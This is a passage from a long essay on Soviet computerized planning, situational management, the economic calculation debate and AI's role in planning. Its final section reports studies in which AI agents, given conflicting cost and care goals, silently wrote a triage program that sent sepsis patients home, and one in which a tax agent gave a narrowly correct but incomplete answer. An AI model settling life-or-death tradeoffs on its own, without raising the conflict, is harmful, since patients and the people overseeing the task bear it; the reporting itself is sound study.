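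Experts disagreed about how much of this to blame on the equipment. Aven (1985), in *Outlook for Management Automation*, judged that the hardware had long lacked the capacity for its tasks. The CIA's contractor thought that the economic environment mattered more, and noted that by the mid-1980s users no longer named hardware and software as their main worry. The cases of Lviv and Barnaul support the contractor's view. Both had systems that other plants envied, but supply rules still limited what they could do. However, the contractor relied heavily on Soviet critics, including Danilov-Danilyan in a 1986 article, so its study does not independently confirm their claims.

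### Did anyone gain power?

Computers slightly strengthened enterprises' position in bargaining with their ministries. Ministry officials had become better at checking requests, so a director needed detailed calculations to get a larger allocation, and a plant with a computer could produce them. A printout also carried some authority. But the ministry could still refuse a request, as it did in Barnaul's case.

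The clearest losers were organizations too small to own a computer. From the 1960s, collective and state farms, service organizations and small local enterprises lost their bookkeeping departments and had to use central offices in the nearest town. The authorities centralized this work largely with tabulators and adding machines. The change moved control over the accounts from one group of people to another without requiring a machine to make any decisions.

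In the mid-1980s, larger changes seemed possible, some toward central control and others away from it. Ministries were building networks to see more of what went on in their factories, while personal computers were letting small organizations process their own figures without sending them to a central office. In Novosibirsk, the Academy of Sciences was developing a system that would keep most data inside the enterprise and limit what went up to the ministry. The CIA study predicted that senior managers might resist such designs for fear of losing control, and junior managers for fear that the designs would actually increase centralization.

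Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, promised enterprises more freedom from their ministries. The contractor proposed measuring whether they were getting it by checking whether the ministries had started to collect less data.

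## Situational management and Soviet artificial intelligence, 1964 to 1989

From the 1960s, a circle of Soviet mathematicians, engineers and psychologists doubted that anyone could run a very large system by calculating the best plan at the centre, however good the data and the machines. Their objection was harder to address than most complaints about automated management systems, which concerned poor data, incentives or machines, problems that a reformer could hope to fix.

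Part of this circle met every winter from 1961 to 1970 at Komarovo, a resort near Leningrad. According to Kirtchik, they came to agree that large systems are too complex, too uncertain or too computationally demanding for anyone to describe fully and control from one place. The mathematician Dmitry Pospelov built a research programme on this idea. His chief ally was Germogen Pospelov, a former air force general who shared his surname and had begun his career with a dissertation on aircraft rudder controls.

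In 1977 the two men told a conference that the theory of automatic control was in crisis because it dealt only with things that equations can describe, such as a rudder. They argued that equations can't describe a big town, a factory or an economic district, because it is active and has a certain "freedom of choice", as Computer Museum's *Germogen Sergeevich Pospelov* reports. Its goals also keep changing, they said, and nobody can put them into a formula.

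A seaport, one of Dmitry Pospelov's examples, has all these difficulties, and a better computer helps with some more than others. A model of the port may omit that one crane slips in wet weather, which more sensors could correct. The port's purpose is harder to specify. It should unload ships quickly, keep cargo dry, avoid overtime and hold a berth free for a ship in trouble. Kantorovich's method requires exchange rates between such goals, such as how many hours of delay are worth a night of overtime, and these rates change when a storm is coming. A faster computer does not help when captains exploit the program's rules. If the program gives priority to perishable cargo, captains will soon declare a few crates of fruit to qualify.

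Pospelov concluded that nobody could optimize such a system. That seems right for the port as a whole, though a computer can still find the quickest order for unloading one ship.

### Lorries without a dispatcher

The mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin proposed the "learning automaton" as an alternative to central control. It has a few internal states, each tied to an action. After every action it receives a reward or a penalty and moves to a neighbouring state.

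Suppose an automaton sends a lorry each morning to either the north or the south depot for a load. It has three states for each depot, numbered from 1, the closest to switching depots, to 3, the furthest from switching. If the lorry returns with a load, the automaton moves up one state, unless it is already at 3. If the lorry returns empty, the automaton moves down one state, or from state 1 to state 1 for the other depot.

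| Morning | State | Result | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | South 1 | No load | North 1 |
| 2 | North 1 | Load | North 2 |
| 3 | North 2 | Load | North 3 |
| 4 | North 3 | No load | North 2 |
| 5 | North 2 | Load | North 3 |

The lorry kept using the better depot despite the failure on the fourth morning. The automaton has no map or forecast, and its present state is its only record of the past.

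Suppose the north depot has a load on 80 percent of mornings and the south depot on 40 percent. With one state per depot, the lorry switches after every failure. Over a long period it must switch from north to south as often as it switches back, so:

share of mornings in the north × 0.2 = share in the south × 0.6

The lorry therefore goes north on 75 percent of mornings. If each depot has more than one state, each deeper northern state is occupied four times as often as the one before it (0.8 ÷ 0.2), and each deeper southern state only two thirds as often (0.4 ÷ 0.6). Two states per depot raise the northern share to 90 percent, and three raise it to about 97 percent.

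Extra memory makes the lorry slower to respond to change. If the north depot closes, a lorry at North 3 switches to the south only after three empty mornings. Memory also helps much less when both choices are poor. If there are loads on 40 percent of mornings in the north and 20 percent in the south, the lorry finds no load too often to settle at either depot, and even with an unlimited number of states it would go north only 75 percent of the time.

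Ten such lorries might choose each morning between a north depot with six loads a day and a south depot with four. No dispatcher assigns them, they exchange no messages, and none has any information about how many loads each depot holds. If eight go north, two come away empty, and over the following days some of those that have missed out more often switch. Sometimes too many switch, and a few then find no load in the south. Once six go north and four go south, every lorry gets a load every morning and none switches again.

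Tsetlin and his colleagues believed that such local coordination made the parts of a system work together better than central control did. In 1984 Dmitry Pospelov and Viktor Varshavsky, who had worked with Tsetlin, published *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor*, a popular book on these ideas. Kirtchik points out that applying the argument to organizations would contradict the official ideology of a state run from the top.

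Somebody still has to decide what counts as a reward for the lorries. If there are only eight lorries, all of them get loads whether they split six and two, five and three, or four and four, and they stay with whichever split they reach first. If the southern loads are medicine, two of the four may sit in the depot indefinitely. A health official could change that by making medicine count for more than other loads, which would steer the lorries without giving them orders. People can therefore still argue over who sets the goal, even when there is no conductor to give daily orders.

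### How a dispatcher decides

Dmitry Pospelov looked for a model of control in the work of people who already ran complicated systems. From 1964 to 1970 he and the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin held a seminar in Moscow on what engineers could learn from the study of human thinking. Pospelov relied heavily on Pushkin's studies of railway dispatchers.

In their 1972 book *Thinking and Automata*, Pushkin and Pospelov criticized the General Problem Solver, a well-known American program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. They said it treated every problem as a maze, in which the solver picks the best turning at each junction. In real work, the maze is not given in advance. A dispatcher with a broken-down goods train, for example, has no list of options. He has to notice that a locomotive is standing idle two stations away before he can consider borrowing it. Pushkin and Pospelov proposed a machine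 that would store a model of its surroundings and build the maze itself.

Pospelov thought this model should consist of signs with meanings, as a language does, and called it "semiotic". His 1975 paper *Semiotic Models in Artificial Intelligence Problems* argued that artificial intelligence now needed a theory of such systems, as it had needed formal logic at the start. Situational management is the method of control he built on these models.

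Situational management depends on there being far more situations than responses. If each of a port's ten berths can be empty, loading, unloading, reserved or out of order, the port has 5^10 possible situations, nearly ten million, without counting the weather. A dispatcher may have only thirty kinds of order to give. Many situations must therefore call for the same order, and the computer sorts them into classes.

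In *Опыт интеллектуализации методов ситуационного моделирования*, A. Ya. Fridman (2022) describes a later system based on Pospelov's theory, intended for mines, ecosystems and administrative regions. Applied to a port, the procedure would run roughly like this:

1. The dispatcher describes the situation in a few facts. A ship with fruit is waiting outside, berth 3 is free but its crane is weak, and berth 5 will be free soon.
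2. The computer adds connected facts from its model, such as that the refrigerated wagons for the fruit arrive tonight.
3. It places the completed situation in a class, here "urgent cargo, good berth free soon, onward transport not yet here".
4. It proposes the response that goes with the class, which is to hold the ship and reserve berth 5.
5. The dispatcher accepts this or does something else, such as using berth 3 with a mobile crane. The model gains a rule from the result, and the next fruit ship may get a different proposal.

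An ordinary program would have no use for words like "soon" and "near". Pospelov developed what he called pseudo-physical logics to handle them, with values such as "very far", "quite far" and "neither far nor close". A rule might state that if the crane is very close to the ship and the ship is very close to the shed, then the crane is close to the shed, without anyone having to measure the distances.

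Fridman left this convenient but approximate reasoning out of his own system because he was looking for chains of dependent failures, which arise from exact combinations of conditions. The word "close", for example, might describe both a crane that can reach the hold and one that is a metre short. He also found that the systems he built on lacked formal definitions of a situation and a scenario, which suggests that their users had to supply a good deal of judgement.

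His system does refer one kind of problem, circular dependence, to its user. It often prompts the user to approve or forbid the circle, because such a circle may be an error or a normal feature of an economy, as when coal mining needs steel and steelmaking needs coal.

The system also compares alternatives by a single number, which Pospelov had tried to do without. The number is calculated from how far each result is from its target and how much deviation a superior will tolerate. The dispatcher still describes the port in his own words, but somebody above him has written the formula used to judge it. The score is 0 when every target is met exactly and 1 when every result is at the edge of its tolerance. Suppose ships should wait 10 hours, give or take 5, and cranes should be busy 80 percent of the time, give or take 10. A day with 15 hours' waiting and cranes busy 70 percent of the time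 scores 1, which is just acceptable. If the superior cuts the tolerance for waiting to 2.5 hours, the same day scores √((2² + 1²)/2), or about 1.6, and counts as a failure.

In a paper written in memory of Pospelov, Kolesnikov describes how researchers in Kaliningrad used Pospelov's ideas on situational management to design and introduce a dispatching system for a sea fishing port. But Kirtchik judges that the Soviet programme as a whole stayed much more speculative than its American counterparts and had fewer industrial uses.

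### Granite and the field that "does not exist"

Germogen Pospelov applied the approach to the national economy. His team at the Academy of Sciences' computing centre worked out the principles in the early 1970s, and in the 1980s he piloted a system called Granite. It was meant to join the separate management systems of Soviet industry into one network and help planning bodies coordinate their actions. Unlike the planning models of Fedorenko's institute, Granite was to accept descriptions in words as well as figures.

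With a related system, MAVR, an engineer described a device in ordinary technical terms. The program linked the description to stored knowledge about such devices, built a mathematical model from it, and assembled the calculations from ready-made parts. According to Computer Museum, MAVR produced a draft design for a refrigeration plant with 12 units in 8 hours of computer time. A team of 12 would have spent 1,600 to 3,800 working hours on it, or three to eight weeks per person.

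MAVR mattered for control as well as speed. Until then, most users had depended on a programmer to turn their problem into code, which gave the programmer a large say in what the computer worked out. Pospelov wanted specialists to put their questions to the machine directly. That would have shifted influence from programmers to the people who decided what knowledge the system stored. This hardly matters for a refrigeration plant, since a bad design fails its tests. But an official using Granite would have found it much harder to discover that a stored rule about steel was ten years old, or that a ministry had written it to serve its own interests.

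In 1986 Germogen Pospelov asked the Academy to set up a council on artificial intelligence, and told it that artificial intelligence in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist". The Academy set up the council the next year. Pospelov estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 people in the field and that the United States probably had several thousand.

The two positions are more compatible than they seem. For Pospelov, "artificial intelligence" was a metaphor for getting a computer to produce some of the results of human creative work. He compared the computer to a piano, which can be well or badly tuned and well or badly played, but remains an instrument. In a later essay he was more cautious, writing only that real artificial intellect was unrealistic for the time being. He added that it could not exist purely as a program, but would have to act on its surroundings and experience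 their response.

It is odd to take reassurance from that last condition, because a dispatching system comes close to meeting it. The system orders ships to move and then receives new information about their movements. Even Tsetlin's automaton, which nobody would call intelligent, acts and receives a response.

The Soviet leaders of the field also defined it in terms of human thinking. They often classed chess programs as operations research, including Kaissa, a world computer chess champion, because Kaissa did not imitate the way people choose moves. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who later became famous for their theory of how machines learn from data, did not belong to the Academy's bodies on artificial intelligence. The chess grandmaster Mikhail Botvinnik was closer to the Soviet mainstream. He spent decades on a program modelled on how a chess master thinks, but never got it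 to play competitive chess. He proposed using it to plan power-station repairs and eventually the national economy.

### Glushkov's automatic laboratory

Glushkov also sat on the Academy's artificial intelligence bodies, but he expected much more of machines. *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR* (CIA, 1964) describes a June 1962 conference in Moscow where the physiologist Pyotr Anokhin argued that a machine could solve only the problems that people set it. Glushkov and the engineer A. A. Feldbaum replied that some machines already set themselves smaller problems in order to solve a large one. Glushkov thought a machine could be smarter than a person or even a group, but never smarter than human society as a whole.

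Twenty years later, he wrote in his recollections that he expected this to lead to computers that would process the results of experiments, then test hypotheses and build theories, "first dialogically and then independently". His ultimate goal was to fully automate the development of science and technology. Computers would design experiments, set up the equipment, interpret the results, check old theories and replace them where necessary.

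He reached this goal by looking for delays. Glushkov noted that if processing the results takes half the time of an experiment, automating it can at most double the speed. In one project, on a laser for nuclear fusion, a computer processed the results in about a day, but adjusting the equipment took half a year. Even instant processing would have saved little more than half a percent of the time, so robots had to do the adjusting as well. Applying this reasoning repeatedly eventually removes people from every stage, because whatever they still do by hand becomes the next delay.

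It is also hard to reconcile with the limit Glushkov had set in 1962. Science is something society does as a whole, with many people checking and correcting one another. A system that designed the experiments, wrote the theories and judged the old ones would be doing much of that work itself. Glushkov did not say who would check its theories or decide what it should investigate.

### Copying the dispatcher

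Glushkov's plan would clearly leave people with less to do. The Pospelovs' plan looks safer, because it starts from a person's judgement and uses that person's language. A dispatcher who reads "hold the ship, the wagons arrive tonight" can object that the wagons have just come in. If he sees only a table of shadow prices, he can't easily tell what is wrong.

But the same method gradually records the knowledge that makes the dispatcher hard to replace. Suppose he handles 200 situations a shift, and at first the model has no suitable class for 50 of them. He deals with these himself, and each of his answers can become a rule, so after a year perhaps only 5 a shift are new. The computer proposes answers to the other 195 in seconds, but he still has to approve them, which takes six and a half hours at two minutes each. By Glushkov's reasoning, the dispatcher is now the source of delay, and a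 port director under pressure to turn ships round faster has good reason to let the familiar cases go through without his approval. The dispatcher's successor, who never handled those cases, will be worse at spotting a wrong answer.

A port could also have replaced the dispatcher with a program that did not copy human judgement, if it cleared ships faster. Kaissa, for example, played championship chess without imitating a chess master. Nobody could have read the reasons for such a program's decisions, whereas situational management at least leaves rules that people can inspect and dispute. Whether anyone is free to act on those objections depends on what the director lets the dispatcher overrule, which Dmitry Pospelov's logic of "near" and "soon" does not affect.

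Kirtchik reads the programme as implying that an intelligent machine would eventually take control when complexity overwhelms a human. Somebody has to judge when that has happened, and people at the port would probably disagree. A dispatcher who holds a ship for reasons he can't explain may be overwhelmed, or he may have noticed something missing from the model.

The programme won official recognition just as interest in planning was collapsing. In 1987 the Academy's leadership made artificial intelligence a high priority, and in 1989 Dmitry Pospelov became president of the new Soviet Association for Artificial Intelligence. By then reformers were calling for a "market mechanism" to coordinate the economy without central direction.

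## Could today's computers plan an economy? The calculation debate up to 2026

The reformers who wanted a market mechanism in 1989 took a side in a dispute that the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began in 1920. Mises argued that when a state owns every mine and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. Without those prices, he said, planners cannot tell which way of making something is cheaper.

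Suppose a factory can make a pump with 2 hours of machine time and 6 hours of labour, or with 4 hours of machine time and 2 hours of labour. The first method uses less machine time and the second uses less labour, so comparing their totals requires a rate of exchange between the two. If an hour of machine time is worth one hour of labour, the second method uses less in total, the equivalent of 6 hours of labour against 8. But if it is worth three, the first method uses less, at 12 against 14. In a market, rents and wages provide this rate.

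The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936–37 that a planning board could find the rate by trial and error. The board would announce a price for machine time and order managers to use whichever method cost least. It would raise the price if managers asked for more machine time than the country had, and lower it if machines stood idle.

Friedrich Hayek, who agreed with Mises about socialism, argued in 1945 that the main difficulty was gathering the facts a planner would need, rather than calculating with them. These facts are scattered among millions of people, and many are temporary or hard to put into words. A shipper may know which vessel will sail half empty next week, and a foreman may have a feel for an old machine he could not write down. Prices let such people coordinate without pooling what they know. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economize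 on it, though most never learn whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

In an essay published in 1967, two years after his death, Lange wrote that he would now put the equations into a computer and have the answer in less than a second. He considered the market's trial and error old-fashioned, though he accepted that some problems might be too large for any computer.

Linear programming does give Lange an answer to Mises about the pumps, because it can value machine time without anyone buying or selling a machine. If the factory has 100 hours of machine time and 150 hours of labour, it can make at most 25 pumps by either method alone. The best plan makes 20 pumps by the first method and 15 by the second, 35 in all. Its shadow prices are 0.2 pumps for an hour of machine time and 0.1 for an hour of labour, so an hour of machine time is worth twice as much as an hour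 of labour.

Linear programming does help with the pumps, contrary to the claim in a defence of Mises on the teaching site Liberty Classroom that it "does nothing to solve this problem". The defence is stronger on Mises's other objection, that the future is uncertain. A shadow price calculated from this year's figures does not settle whether to build a pump factory that will last thirty years. The calculation also requires someone to have already supplied the stocks, the methods and the goal.

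### How long the calculation would take

Lange's promise of an answer in under a second depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the economy. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, used the best guarantee then known for solving a linear programme:

number of steps ∝ (m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of limits, and ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows in proportion to n, the work grows as the 3.5th power of n. Going from a thousand quantities to ten million multiplies n by 10^4 and the work by 10^14. Accepting an error of 10 percent instead of 1 percent only halves the number of steps.

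In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a problem with 12 million variables, the usual count of Soviet products, in a few minutes on a desktop machine. But a plan must also account for transport, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to a buyer in Moscow. With a thousand locations, 12 million products become 12 billion variables. Shalizi made the generous assumption that the smaller problem took one second, and found that the larger one would still take about a thousand years.

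That result depends almost entirely on the exponent:

| Work grows as this power of the size | Time for 12 billion variables, if 12 million take one second |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17 minutes |
| 1.5 | 9 hours |
| 2 | 12 days |
| 3 | 32 years |
| 3.5 | 1,000 years |

The 3.5th power comes from a worst-case guarantee, and solvers must often do much better. If solving time usually grew at that rate, a desktop that needed five minutes for ten million variables would solve a problem with a thousand variables in three trillionths of a second, which is too short for even one addition. The large problems that people solved in 2012 must therefore have had some structure that made them easier, and the question is whether a national economy has it too.

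Shalizi doubted that computers could plan a whole economy. The problem would be easiest if the economy split into independent parts that computers could solve separately, but every part needs labour, which is limited. Planners could ignore the connections and let each computer optimize its own part, but then each computer would resemble a firm, and the mismatches between their plans would resemble the disorder of a market.

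Calculating only the prices and letting enterprises do the rest, as Fedorenko's institute had hoped to do, would not help either. As far as anyone knew in 2012, finding the best prices was as hard as finding the best plan. Trading in pairs can be faster, and Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell in which traders get close to balancing prices in a time that grows as the square of the number of goods. But this procedure is itself a market, and its result depends on who happens to trade with whom first.

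### The case that economies are sparse

The Scottish computer scientist Paul Cockshott (1990), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, had already argued that planners were making the problem harder than it was. For 12 million goods, a full table of how much of each goes into every other would have 144 trillion cells. Almost all would be zero, because most goods need only a few hundred others directly. Keeping only the entries that matter, about a hundred per good, leaves 1.2 billion, which a laptop can store.

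Cockshott's program begins with a list of target outputs and a random division of the country's stocks among industries. It finds the input that limits each industry and moves the surplus of every other input into a common reserve. It then gives the reserve to the industries furthest below target, scales back those furthest above the average, and repeats. He estimated that planning a million products would take between 10 and 100 billion steps, or about a minute at most on the fastest machines of the time. The number of steps grows slightly faster than the number of products. If the number of rounds stays the same, a problem with 12 billion variables would take roughly 10^15 steps, or about twenty minutes on a machine doing a trillion a second.

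The evidence for this was thin. Cockshott tested the program on imaginary economies filled with random numbers. The first version left usable stocks idle, so he added random disturbance to the search to stop it from settling too early.

In a second essay, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi (2012) objected that Cockshott had solved a much easier problem. The 1990 program assumes one way of making each product, with inputs in fixed proportions. In the pump factory example, it would have only one method on file and would plan 25 pumps, although using both methods gives 35. Shalizi compared this to adding up the resources needed for a plan that somebody has already drawn up. The comparison is a little unfair, since the program also shares out scarce stocks when the targets are out of reach, but he is right that it does not choose between methods. He acknowledged that some of Cockshott's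 later papers do state the full problem.

Cockshott joined the discussion of Shalizi's first essay. According to P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms*, he and the economist Allin Cottrell think their opponents' objections rest on "pathologically inefficient" methods. The sparseness argument succeeds for storage and for adding up inputs. A modern data centre could calculate a balanced plan for a very detailed economy if planners had fixed the methods and the targets in advance. Sparseness helps less in finding the best plan. Shalizi points out that spreading a linear programme over many processors requires more than a table consisting mostly of zeros. The economy must also divide into weakly connected groups, and finding those groups is itself a hard computing problem.

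Cockshott's scoring rule also contains a decision about what people need. It deducts points equal to the square of each product's proportional shortfall. Two goods that are each 10 percent short lose 0.02 points together, while one good that is 20 percent short loses 0.04, so the program tends to spread shortages out. But the rule gives every product the same weight, so a 10 percent shortage of insulin counts as much as a 10 percent shortage of bed sheets.

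### The algorithm of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to an old question about linear programming. The mathematician Sophie Huiberts calls it one of the two big open problems in optimization in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* Mathematicians had known for decades that a computer can solve any linear programme in "polynomial" time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But that size included the number of digits in the data. If a planner changed the steel for a tractor from 3.2 tons to 3.2174 tons, the upper bound on the number of arithmetic operations rose, even though the economy had no more goods or limits. The new algorithm is "strongly polynomial", so its upper bound depends only on the number of variables and limits.

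This settles an important point of theory but removes no obstacle that Gosplan faced. Many Soviet norms were wrong in their first or second digit, so a method that could handle the tenth would not have helped planners. A polynomial-time method can also be too slow to use, because the work can grow as almost any power of the problem's size. If it grew as the square, a machine doing a trillion steps a second could handle 12 million variables in two and a half minutes. If it grew as the fifth power, the same machine would need far longer than the age of the universe. Recht (2026) complains in *Galactus the Devourer*, written a few weeks before the new algorithm, that complexity theory has largely lost sight of the practical question it started from, whether a method works well enough to use.

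People had never waited for the theory. They often use the simplex method, which treats the possible plans as a many-sided solid and moves along its edges from corner to corner, looking for a better plan each time. *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice* (Huiberts, March 2026) described the method as much faster than theory could explain. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) discusses OpenAI's other result, which proves that on some solids even the shortest route between two corners has more edges than any polynomial limit allows. The simplex method could be slow on such solids, but a plan for 12 billion variables has only 12 billion dimensions, while the smallest such solid Huiberts mentions has a number of dimensions written as a 1 followed by ten million trillion zeros.

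Another result from the same week matters more for planning. Linear programming assumes that planners can scale every activity smoothly up or down, but an airline cannot send half a plane from Moscow to Novosibirsk, and most of the flight's cost is the same whether the plane is full or empty. Steel mills and assembly lines have similar fixed costs. Shalizi considered this worse for planners than the size of the planning problem, because no general method solves such problems efficiently. He added that fixed costs also undermine the standard proof that markets are efficient and, in practice, tend to produce monopolies.

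Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, gave problems of this kind to OpenAI's latest model. Ten of them had remained unsolved after nine years of work on commercial software. An AI agent working alone, usually for about half an hour, outperformed all human-designed programs and handled problems with up to millions of variables. In a few cases the answer was already in the published literature, which the agent could search.

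The agent succeeded partly by designing a special method for each problem. That weakens the objection from 2012, because planners do not need a general method if they can get a new one for each plan. A national plan that included locations would still be thousands of times larger than Rybin's biggest problems, but it would be rash to assume that it will stay out of reach for the century or so that Shalizi once suggested. However, Rybin gave the agents a file that already contained the goal and all the limits, which Gosplan never had.

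### What goes into the file

However fast the computer is, many of the figures it uses still come from directors who have reasons to hide how much they can produce. Shalizi writes that there is "no good mathematical way of dealing with" deliberate lies.

Meters and automatic stock records make it harder to lie in some reports, but they help much less with Hayek's problem, because some of what planners need to know does not exist until somebody acts. Suppose a customer calls at noon and offers double the usual price for ten pumps by morning. The foreman tries running an old press at night and finds that it works. An honest report the day before would not have mentioned this, because nobody had a reason to try it before the offer.

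Buyers also learn what they want by choosing. People who voted for a plan might still dislike what it delivered, since they can only guess beforehand how they will feel about more towels and fewer coats. Shalizi therefore thinks any plan needs continuous feedback from users to producers, and that markets provide it without anyone tracing the whole chain. This feedback can come from stock levels as well as from prices, as when a shelf empties by Tuesday. Soviet planners could have responded to stock levels if shops had been able to return what they could not sell.

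Shops now record far more than they did in Hayek's day, and every till receipt in the country would together give a planner a detailed picture of demand. But those receipts are informative because buyers had alternatives and had to give something up. If the state fixed what was on the shelves, the receipts would mostly show what people accepted for lack of alternatives. Some socialists propose to keep the choice but drop the market by giving people tokens to exchange for goods. Shalizi asks how that differs from a market. If production responds to how people spend their tokens, the scheme has a market's main feature; otherwise, nobody is using the information the tokens provide.

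New products are even harder to plan. A planning table has a row for every existing good, with figures from people who have made it before, but it has no row or figures for an invention. A perfectly efficient plan could even prevent inventions, because it leaves no steel or working hours for projects that will probably fail. Institutions other than markets can support invention. Shalizi notes that Western governments paid for the early development of microelectronics and satellite navigation for military reasons, long before there was much commercial demand, though he admits he does not understand innovation well enough to say which arrangements it needs. A planning office could set aside a tenth of its resources for experiments, but it would have to choose them without the kind of figures it uses for the rest of the plan.

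Finally, the file needs a goal. Soviet economists had argued over who should set it, and the detail that modern computing allows would make the job much bigger. A planner who spent one second valuing each of 12 billion variables would need more than 1,600 working years. A parliament could vote on totals such as "clothing" or "medical care" and leave officials to fill in the rest. But the officials' work would not be purely technical, because choosing between children's coats and dress shirts is as much a matter of values as choosing between clothing and medicine.

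Markets also settle such questions, and not always well. They respond to demand only when money backs it, so a rich buyer's whim can outweigh a poor family's need for food. Shalizi, who rejects a fully planned economy, thinks this is as much a choice of values as a planner's formula is. He sees it as a reason to combine markets with a much more equal distribution of money.

### Do large firms prove that planning works?

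Supporters of planning often point to companies such as Walmart and Amazon, whose managers use computers rather than internal markets to move goods between warehouses. The economist Herbert Simon made a more general version of the point in a 1991 passage that Shalizi quotes at length. Simon imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The Martian would see mostly green in both the United States and the Soviet Union, because most people work inside organizations and take instructions there.

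This is good evidence against the belief that people can coordinate only through prices. It also shows that the scale of planning has no fixed limit. Shalizi expects more planning to become feasible as computers improve, and describes the obstacles as matters of "scale, not principle".

But firms plan with help from the markets around them. A retailer deciding between nappies and towels can compare what each would earn. It pays market prices for lorries and warehouse space, so it does not have to work out how else the country could have used them. Its customers can go elsewhere, and if it plans badly for long enough, it closes. A national planning office that owned every shop and supplier would have none of these checks.

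A country run as one firm could not simply aim for profit either. A firm's profit is a claim on things other people make, but the country would set both its selling prices and the prices of its supplies, so it could report any profit it liked by changing the price list. In his first essay, Shalizi credited profit with giving firms a goal that is "both unambiguous and blinkered". In the second, he conceded that other clear goals were possible. A hospital system might try to minimize deaths and an army to deliver fuel on time, and both can plan on a large scale. But like firms, they buy most of what they need at prices somebody else has set.

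The success of large firms therefore supports planning by organizations with a limited purpose inside a wider economy, but it is much weaker evidence that planning could replace that economy. Shalizi observes that governments already plan in ways that avoid the enormous calculation. A central bank, for example, sets a few important prices and lets everyone else respond.

### What AI adds to the argument

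The idea that AI could make central planning work is older than today's models. Cockshott presented his 1990 program as an application of AI. He compared each industry to a nerve cell that exchanges signals with its suppliers and customers, with the cell's firing rate representing the industry's output. He also described a market as a very slow computer, because each price change has to wait for factories to alter what they produce. In his account, the calculation never finishes because resources and tastes keep changing in the meantime.

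Current AI gives planners a way to use information that nobody has put into a table, which neither Lange nor Cockshott had. A language model can find in a port's maintenance notes that one crane slips in the rain. It can also question a foreman in ordinary language, much as Dmitry Pospelov hoped to do with dispatchers. This is a partial answer to Hayek, since some knowledge stayed local only because recording it was too much trouble. It doesn't help when the foreman has reasons to keep quiet, or when nobody has the knowledge yet because, for example, nobody has tried running an old press at night. Firms would also have these tools, so factories could use AI to write more convincing requests for steel even as the ministry used it to check them.

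The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans offered a different view of the technology in *Science* in 2025. They argued that people should think of large AI models as social technologies, comparable to markets and bureaucracies, more than as intelligent beings. All three condense what many people know into a form that others can use. A price condenses information about the supply and demand for tin, an official category condenses thousands of individual cases, and a model condenses a vast body of text.

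If that is right, a large model is another kind of summary and could not take in the whole economy. Every summary leaves something out. A buyer cannot tell from the price of tin whether a mine has closed, and Gosplan's footwear balance could hide a shortage of work boots. A planner who asked a model how many boots a mining town needed might get a sensible figure based on what people have written about such towns. But if the mine had hired two hundred people that morning, the figure would be too low until somebody reported the change or the boots ran out.

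## Goals, data and human approval: Soviet arguments tested on AI decisions today

A language model estimates how many boots a mining town needs without using a rule about boots, but Glushkov's network would have needed one. An official would have set a norm, such as one pair per miner every eight months, and a program would have multiplied it by the number of miners. If the town then ran short, an engineer could have traced the mistake to the norm, the headcount or the multiplication.

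Developers build a language model differently, without writing instructions for particular subjects such as boots. They start with a program containing billions of adjustable numbers and have it predict the next word in a piece of text. They compare the prediction with the actual word and adjust the numbers slightly to make the next prediction closer. After repeating this over a huge amount of text, they train the model further by rewarding good answers. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, described such systems in September 2026 as "grown more than designed" and conceded that the company did not fully understand them, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026).

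The defenders of cybernetics could say in 1955 that whatever a computer did came from the people who programmed it. That is true of the boot norm but only loosely true of a language model, because developers choose the texts and the rewards and then find out what behaviour they have produced. This weakens the Soviet objections that assumed computers follow written rules. Other objections concerned the people around the computer, and those still apply to a new kind of computer.

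### Stating the goal

The economists who argued about optimal planning agreed that a computer could find the best plan only after somebody defined "best". Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of tests based on tax work, includes an example of what can go wrong when the definition is too narrow. A client called Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An American homeowner must usually have lived in a property for at least two of the five years before the sale to keep up to $250,000 of the gain free of tax. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use files and software by itself, correctly answered that either date would work.

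It left out that Anna would stop qualifying for the tax break around the end of August 2027, so she could lose it if her buyer dropped out and the next sale took too long. She had asked about two dates, but she wanted to pay less tax. This gap is mild, since the January sale would have to be delayed by seven months, but a good accountant would still have mentioned it. Surge AI sells training data and tests to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding such gaps.

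The stakes are higher when the person who sets a task leaves a hard choice open. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They tested each program on 100 patient records, 28 of them sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 percent of the cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

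No program could do both. If the program treats t patients, the average cost in dollars is 500 + 35t. Even with perfect diagnosis, the options are these:

| Patients treated | Average cost | Sepsis cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | $990 | 14 |
| 20 | $1,200 | 8 |
| 27 | $1,445 | 1 |

The researchers deliberately made the goals conflict. Each extra patient saved cost $3,500, and nobody told the agents whether to spend it. A linear programme would have shown that these demands had no solution, but the agents still wrote a program that sent some patients home.

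The choice also depended on whether a single agent or a team made it, which has nothing to do with the value of a life. The researchers gave the same task, with the same goals and data, to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tried, the teams' programs caught a share of the sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients.

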